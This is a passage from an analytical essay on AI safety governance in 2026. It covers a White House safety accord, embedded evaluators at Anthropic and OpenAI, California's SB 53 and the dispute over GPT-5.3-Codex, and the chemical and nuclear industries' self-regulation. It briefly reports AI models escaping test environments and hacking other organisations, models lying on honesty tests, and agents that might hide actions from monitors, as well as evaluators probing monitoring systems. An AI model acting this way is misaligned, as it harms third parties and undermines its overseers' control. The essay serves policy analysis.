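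He wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they had complied with that law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and strongly agrees with both points. These positions count against the charge that Anthropic wanted regulation mainly as a shield, since a company seeking one would more likely ask Congress to override state laws and limit lawsuits.

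Amodei still defended voluntary action as a way to influence rivals. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he said those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also claimed that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he acknowledged that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

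Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic thereby encourages both a race towards superintelligence and a race towards better safety practices. He thinks even the best of those practices are far from adequate, so the second race does not make up for the first. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff.

The White House opposed the proposal for legislation. In September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety, which was a start on Amodei's third step. But days later, Condon reports, Trump told journalists that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

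## The White House accord of September 2026 and embedded evaluators

President Trump did not want to slow AI down, but on 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how developers should check their most capable models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, not a term for AI that surpasses people, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

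### Four layers of control

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. It also ensures that its models do not hack other systems or get into them in unintended ways.
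2. **Internal checks.** A team inside the company checks that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that staff fix any problems.
3. **Outside audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

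Each layer of oversight is meant to catch what the earlier layers missed. Suppose a company's engineers run a program that monitors its AI agents during training. An internal team discovers that the program does not cover one group of computers. An outside evaluator then finds a way for an agent to hide its actions from the monitor. The board committee hears about both faults and makes sure managers fix them.

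The rule on hacking followed incidents at three signatories. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

Trump published the accord on Truth Social. It is two pages long, and one page holds the signatures. The reported terms set no capability thresholds, no standard for the controls and no qualifications for the auditor, so a company could satisfy them with a superficial audit.

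### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. No federal agency is known to be responsible for checking whether companies follow it.

"Morally binding" therefore means that a company that breaks its word risks its reputation and its standing with the president. The second risk matters to companies that sell to the government or need its permission to export chips. But Trump gave little sign that he would punish anyone, and by telling companies to police themselves, he largely gave up enforcing the commitments himself.

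The threat of legislation could also encourage companies to comply. The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and committed to them whether or not that happened. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. Yet Trump had resisted calls for new AI safety rules, so companies had little reason to expect a law soon. Biden had presented the 2023 commitments as a bridge to regulation, but Congress never passed the legislation.

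The accord is consistent with Trump's opposition to slowing down, because it concerns internal controls and nothing in its reported terms limits how fast a company may improve its models. In June, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) had praised him for removing his predecessor's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

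The two positions would conflict if an auditor found a serious fault that took two months to correct. The company would have to get it fixed, but the accord apparently does not require the company to stop training in the meantime. A company that did stop could expect little support from a government that wants to stay ahead of China.

### Compared with the commitments of 2023

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
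|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Models covered | Mainly new public releases more powerful than existing models | Frontier models during training and deployment |
| Outside checking | Outside experts attack the models, but nobody audits the company's compliance | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| When tests reveal a danger | The company describes it in a public report | The company fixes it, and a board committee oversees this |
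| Public reporting | A report on each significant new model | None known |
| Deadlines | None | None known |
| Penalties | None | None |

The accord's biggest improvement is that it applies during training. This matters because the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI agents in a test environment, not from a released product. The duty to fix problems is also new.

The public may learn less under the accord, however. Wang and her colleagues could score companies on the 2023 commitments because some of the promised work had to be public. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's directors, so outsiders will have almost nothing to score unless the auditors can also publish. The accord also appears to leave out several subjects the 2023 commitments covered, including watermarks and rewards for people who report flaws.

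Musk's company, one of the larger absences from the 2023 list, signed this time. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the original seven companies, did not, and neither did any Chinese developer. A signatory that delays a model to fix a fault could still lose customers to a company that did not sign.

The accord also does not address the government's own access to models. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier systems, which supported his June executive order. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that the process was confidential even though it gave the government priority access. The accord, by contrast, was public from the day Trump signed it.

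### Early support and doubts

Zuckerberg defended the accord at the White House, where he stressed the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. These meetings could supply the detail the accord lacks. But a voluntary accord cannot change antitrust law, so the companies would still have to be careful about discussing how fast to develop their models.

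Four days before the signing, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra had raised a more basic doubt about auditing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She called verification and auditing valuable but worried that people were discussing them before settling what auditors would check and how. Financial auditors check standardised claims by settled methods, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their systems, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that risk. A company can report good results on an alignment test when its training has only taught the model to do well on that test.

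Her objection applies more to some controls than to others. An auditor can establish fairly reliably whether a monitor covers every agent, but would find it much harder to establish that a model would never try to escape control. Cotra proposes that companies publish the evidence so that people other than the chosen auditor can examine it.

By December 2026, the best-documented steps under the accord were those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both let outside evaluators work inside the company and cited the accord when they announced this. The accord was probably not the main cause, because Amodei had already committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his September essay on pacing, and Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Altman's promise is a small example of a company matching a rival's precaution instead of undercutting it, although OpenAI's first version was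 much more limited. Less is known about what Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have done since they signed.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators would instead see this information and publish their conclusions.

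Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment staff can. SecureBio and Accenture have less access and narrower rights to publish.

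Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Extensive redactions could have much the same effect as a veto. METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report on 5 November, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, including evidence for an unwelcome conclusion. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

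Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also considers personal ties, quoting METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

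The ties are a weakness, because people find it harder to write a damaging report about their friends. But few people outside this small community know how to test a frontier model for deception, so stricter rules might exclude many of the most capable evaluators. Several evaluators from different fields would help, as long as all of them can publish.

Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The staff shortage may be easier to fix, since METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The objection about authority still holds under the October terms. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR in the building, and if Anthropic asked it to leave, METR could do little beyond protesting publicly.

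### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it expects to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
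| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems | Findings from each assessment |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

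These arrangements are temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and the two organisations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not agreed the details. OpenAI could end a critical assessor's access by not renewing the agreement, without having to expel the assessor.

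*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected tests and many records of past training. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

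The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the gravest risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before its release. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers, it could not tell the public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would still receive the full findings and could halt the release.

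Apollo Research faces a different restriction, which applies to what OpenAI employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from system records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that it concerned the monitor. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

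Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work. He also notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work might make OpenAI's models safer, but it would be a weak basis for claiming that an independent auditor had approved OpenAI's controls.

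Some restrictions are reasonable, because every additional person with access to unreleased models is another possible target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Delays can also be sensible. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. If an evaluator finds a way to disable a monitor, OpenAI should fix the flaw before anyone publishes the method. But a delay that lasts until after a launch would deprive customers of a warning when they most need it.

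The arrangements still fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he had pledged "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He still welcomes the programme and considers all four organisations credible.

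It is too early to call this a defection. Altman made his promise only two months before the announcement, and OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. If the assessments planned for 2027 are no broader, OpenAI will have either interpreted "employee level" very narrowly or quietly abandoned the promise. The accord would make this easier because its requirement for an outside evaluator is vaguer, and OpenAI could claim to have met that lower standard instead.

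### Where the comparison with bank examiners fails

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside large banks. Amodei had cited the same precedent in September when he called embedded evaluators the key to verifying promises about pacing. The argument for a year-round presence is that a bank can tidy its records for an annual inspection, but it is harder to hide a bad practice from someone who attends meetings and can look at the systems on any working day.

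The law also bars American banks from refusing entry to examiners, choosing who they are or deciding which records they see. The examiners' agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its managers. METR has none of these powers at Anthropic, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides what they may examine. Evaluators may therefore lose access if they antagonize an AI company, a risk that bank examiners don't face.

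This dependence can affect an evaluator's work even if the company makes no threats. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for a joint study of the risks from their AI agents. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with the companies shaped how it ran the study.

As an embedded evaluator, METR can publish its findings and name the company, which is one advantage it has over bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so most of its influence depends on being able to publish, and the rules on redaction matter more than they would for a regulator.

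### What an evaluator can find, and what it cannot stop

A public scorecard can only cover what companies disclose. If a company's policy doesn't say who can access its model weights, the scorers have to leave the question open. An evaluator with the right permissions could look up who had access.

An evaluator can also compare what a company publishes with what it believes privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference mattered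 because a doubling of the pace was part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

Someone who read only the public report would not have known how close Anthropic already was to that threshold. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Brinsa fairly complains that the public received METR's verdict without most of the evidence, but before the review the public had neither a verdict nor the evidence.

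Evaluators can also test safeguards that outsiders never see. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. A scorecard would probably have given both companies full marks for having a monitoring system.

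An evaluator may still miss a danger, because six people cannot examine everything in a company whose AI agents work around the clock. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. An evaluator who does find a danger cannot halt training, withdraw a model or force the board to act. If Anthropic launched a model over METR's objections because a rival was about to release a better one, METR could only publish its objections, and Anthropic could redact parts of them.

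Embedded evaluators could be more useful for promises that depend on what rivals do, such as Anthropic's conditions for delaying a model and OpenAI's rival clause. Neither company can inspect the other's internal work, but METR now works with both. METR cannot pass on confidential information, so each company would have to let it publish enough for the other company to rely on.

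## Laws that hold companies to their published safety policies

An embedded evaluator can report a company's broken promise but cannot punish it. In California, the Attorney General can seek penalties for some breaches under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that it writes itself. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the Act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

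California's legislators passed SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General make rules about the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but the final version does not.

The main argument for letting companies decide the content of their safety policies is that they have much of the expertise and the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the right safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) accepts this argument but warns that waiting for certainty could leave the public exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws in the meantime.

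### What SB 53 requires

The main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers ten subjects. These include its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the danger that a model used inside the company evades human oversight. The Act doesn't limit how high a developer may set its thresholds or prescribe safeguards for a model that crosses one.

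A company may change its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could perhaps weaken a rule, launch a model a week later and publish its reasons afterwards. The Attorney General might object that the company still had to follow the version on its website at the time of the launch.

By the time a company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Each company explains in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a report.

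This discretion leaves room for narrow readings. On 12 February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Model Republic, which published the Midas Project's account, infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model. If so, the public used a new model for a week before Google published a report on it.

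SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages that risk, or whether it has followed its framework. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. This exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company that breaks its framework through an honest misreading.

Outsiders rarely see a breach, so detecting one depends largely on employees. The Act protects employees who report violations or specific and substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risk, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. But these protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.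 An engineer on a product team who discovered a skipped test might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a company expects to gain $20 million by skipping a test and sees a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be $200 million to deter it. The Attorney General might count many violations, but the fines alone are probably too small to deter a leading developer in a close race. Publicity may matter more, because a court judgment could settle whether a company had broken its promise.

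Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The Attorney General has to rely on news reports, tips from whistleblowers and his own suspicions. SB 53 therefore treats the five forms of defection very differently:

| Form of defection | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Open breach | Illegal if the promise is in the company's legal framework |
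| Quiet non-fulfilment | Also illegal, but the state has to discover it |
| Narrow reading | Illegal only if the company's reading is wrong |
| Use of an escape clause | Legal if the framework contains the clause |
| Rewriting | Legal if the company publishes the change and its reasons in time |

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the law came about five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

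The allegation relies on a table in the framework. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the table requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" if OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work. The requirement has no further condition, but a neighbouring column explaining the risk describes models that could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

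OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in this model. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had used substitutes. It was monitoring the model's internal use, but not in real time, and conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

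OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The requirements column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so OpenAI can argue that a safeguard applies only when the risk beside it is present. The more natural reading is that a model crossing the capability threshold needs every safeguard listed for that threshold. Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

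OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it accepted a lack of evidence for long-range autonomy as enough to conclude that the model didn't have it. The same system card reports that US government testers saw the model find new results after "tens of hours of analysis". This weakens OpenAI's conclusion, though it does not prove long-range autonomy, because the testers may have directed some of that work.

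Even if OpenAI broke the Preparedness Framework, it may not have broken the law, because its framework under SB 53 is a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework. If that document was already in force in February, the disputed safeguard may never have been legally binding. The ban on misleading statements would still apply, because it covers any claim about managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI said at the start of the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which could mislead someone who read no further. But it disclosed the gap later in the card, so a violation of the ban would be hard to prove.

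The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of December 2026, the office does not appear to have announced any action over the allegation.

The dispute returned in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had operated independently for days, which seemed to meet even OpenAI's narrower condition. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about whether the models had reached its Critical threshold. OpenAI could still argue that testing a model is not large-scale internal deployment.

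### What New York, Illinois and the European Union add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California normally allows 15 days. Faster reports would help a regulator investigate before a company finishes preparing its own account, but they do not strengthen the framework.

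Illinois's SB 315 addresses the lack of verification by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover a skipped test that a company would never have reported. But Model Republic warns that audits achieve little if a company writes a framework that is easy to pass.

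The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law, the AI Act. It is more specific than SB 53 about which dangers a framework must cover. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act, but has to show this in another way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

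Fines in Europe can also be much larger, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### False safety claims under older laws

Consumer-protection law can apply to a false safety claim wherever a company makes it, including in a voluntary policy. California has used this law in its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A prosecutor using it has to show that a claim was likely to mislead people, not merely that the company should have been more careful.

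Securities law similarly lets investors sue over losses caused by a material misstatement. It has become more relevant now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Courts often dismiss suits over vague assurances, such as a statement that a company takes safety seriously. They are more likely to consider a suit over a specific statement, such as that a company completed a test before launch.

Neither route generally stops a company from openly withdrawing a promise, such as a promise to pause, because a company that announces the change has not lied about it.

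### Whether enforcement leads companies to promise less

Before these laws, a precise promise carried little more legal risk than a vague one. Now, if a company puts a number in the safety framework it publishes under them, the Attorney General can easily check whether the company has complied with it.

xAI's August 2025 framework shows the problem. According to Model Republic, it ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI risked only criticism. If it made the same promise in its legal framework today, it could face a penalty, and a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the number out.

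Anthropic kept its detailed promises out of its legal framework. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It set out its plan in a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Anthropic wrote that the law ensured companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices as competition intensified. Two months later it openly dropped its promise to pause, and it did not have to change its legal framework to do so because the promise was in the voluntary policy.

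Model Republic calls the compliance framework much thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's explanation for keeping two documents is reasonable. It wanted the voluntary policy to focus on its most important measures instead of covering every legal requirement. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping the pause, including its rivals' carelessness, so the timing does not show that SB 53 caused the change.

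OpenAI also keeps two documents, but its legal framework is stricter than its voluntary one in some respects. The legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the voluntary Preparedness Framework covers only much larger disasters. The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, which the voluntary one does not. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures, and the European code requires signatories to consider manipulation. Legal requirements therefore probably led OpenAI to cover more dangers than it had covered voluntarily.

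OpenAI's rules for responding to those dangers are looser. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable and adapts its safeguards "as appropriate". Most of its levels for loss of control are "exploratory". The sections on assessing and reducing risk contain no equivalent of the specific misalignment safeguard at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

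OpenAI has also asked for a stricter law. California said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, though it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company that wanted only to minimise its obligations would be unlikely to ask for this, but the new rule would also bind its rivals.

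Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore kept some of their most specific promises in documents that they treat as voluntary, but neither is known to have deleted a promise because of SB 53. California could make the voluntary documents binding too, but companies might then shorten or withdraw them. Minimum standards for the frameworks that the law requires would avoid that problem, because a company could not escape them by promising less. According to Ziosi and her co-authors, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed those frameworks should be.

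## What voluntary safety programmes in other industries achieved

It is too early to tell whether the laws behind AI companies' safety policies work, but American chemical manufacturers and nuclear power companies have run voluntary safety programmes for decades. Each industry started its programme after a disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. The nuclear programme has the better record, and a regulator also backed it.

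### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its reputation.

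Every member of the association had to take part. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A company had to keep reducing its waste but decided by how much, similar to how an AI company chooses the thresholds in its own safety framework. In principle it could comply by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

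King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. A simple total of emissions would have been misleading, because chemicals differ in toxicity and plants differ in size, so they built their measure in three steps:

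1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and subtracted the prediction from the actual figure. A positive result meant that the plant was dirtier than similar plants.
3. They averaged the results across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

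On this measure, members improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction that it would probably have made anyway.

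However, members may have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The measure also leaves out accidents, which Bhopal had made the industry's most notorious problem.

### Joining for the label

King and Lenox also found that members tended to be large, well known and heavily dependent on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than other companies of similar size in the same line of business. Heavy polluters had good reason to join, because membership made them look like everyone else and outsiders could not easily tell which members were making an effort. Economists call this adverse selection. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left, so the problem did not obviously get worse with time.

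Members of the chemical industry's programme seem to have gained some protection from the public and from regulators, although their emissions improved no faster than other companies'. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to the others after the industry had set up the programme. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief*, found that members received fewer planned government inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones.

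Something similar could happen with AI pledges, because companies that never published the safety framework they promised in Seoul could still present themselves as signatories.

### Accidents and outside certification

The programme may have done more to prevent accidents. Members' plants did have more accidents than other plants (1.59 per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12), but companies with riskier plants may have been more likely to join. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) tried to separate the programme's effect from this difference in who joined. The law was already forcing some companies to cut certain air pollutants, so joining cost them little extra. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran assumed that this legal pressure affected whether a company joined but not how many accidents it had.

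They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66. Membership probably did prevent some accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, a presentation of this research, explains why safety might improve when pollution did not. Preventing accidents often takes little more than managers' attention, and it saves a company money on liability and insurance. Cutting pollution can mean redesigning a production process, often for no financial return. On this account, companies kept the part of the pledge that served their own interests.

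From 2005 the association required outside certification, which should have made it harder to join for the label alone. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

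One possible explanation is that certifiers checked companies' procedures rather than their emissions. If a programme requires procedures but sets no limit on emissions, a certifier cannot fail a company that has the procedures but pollutes heavily. An auditor of an AI company would have the same problem if the company's framework required tests but didn't specify what result would stop a release.

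### Peer inspection of nuclear reactors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over 100 interviews to explain how the industry changed. The title refers to the companies' discovery that an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin all of them.

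The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling relied heavily on Rees in 2011 when it considered whether oil companies should copy INPO. At that time 26 companies operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and reviewing their findings.

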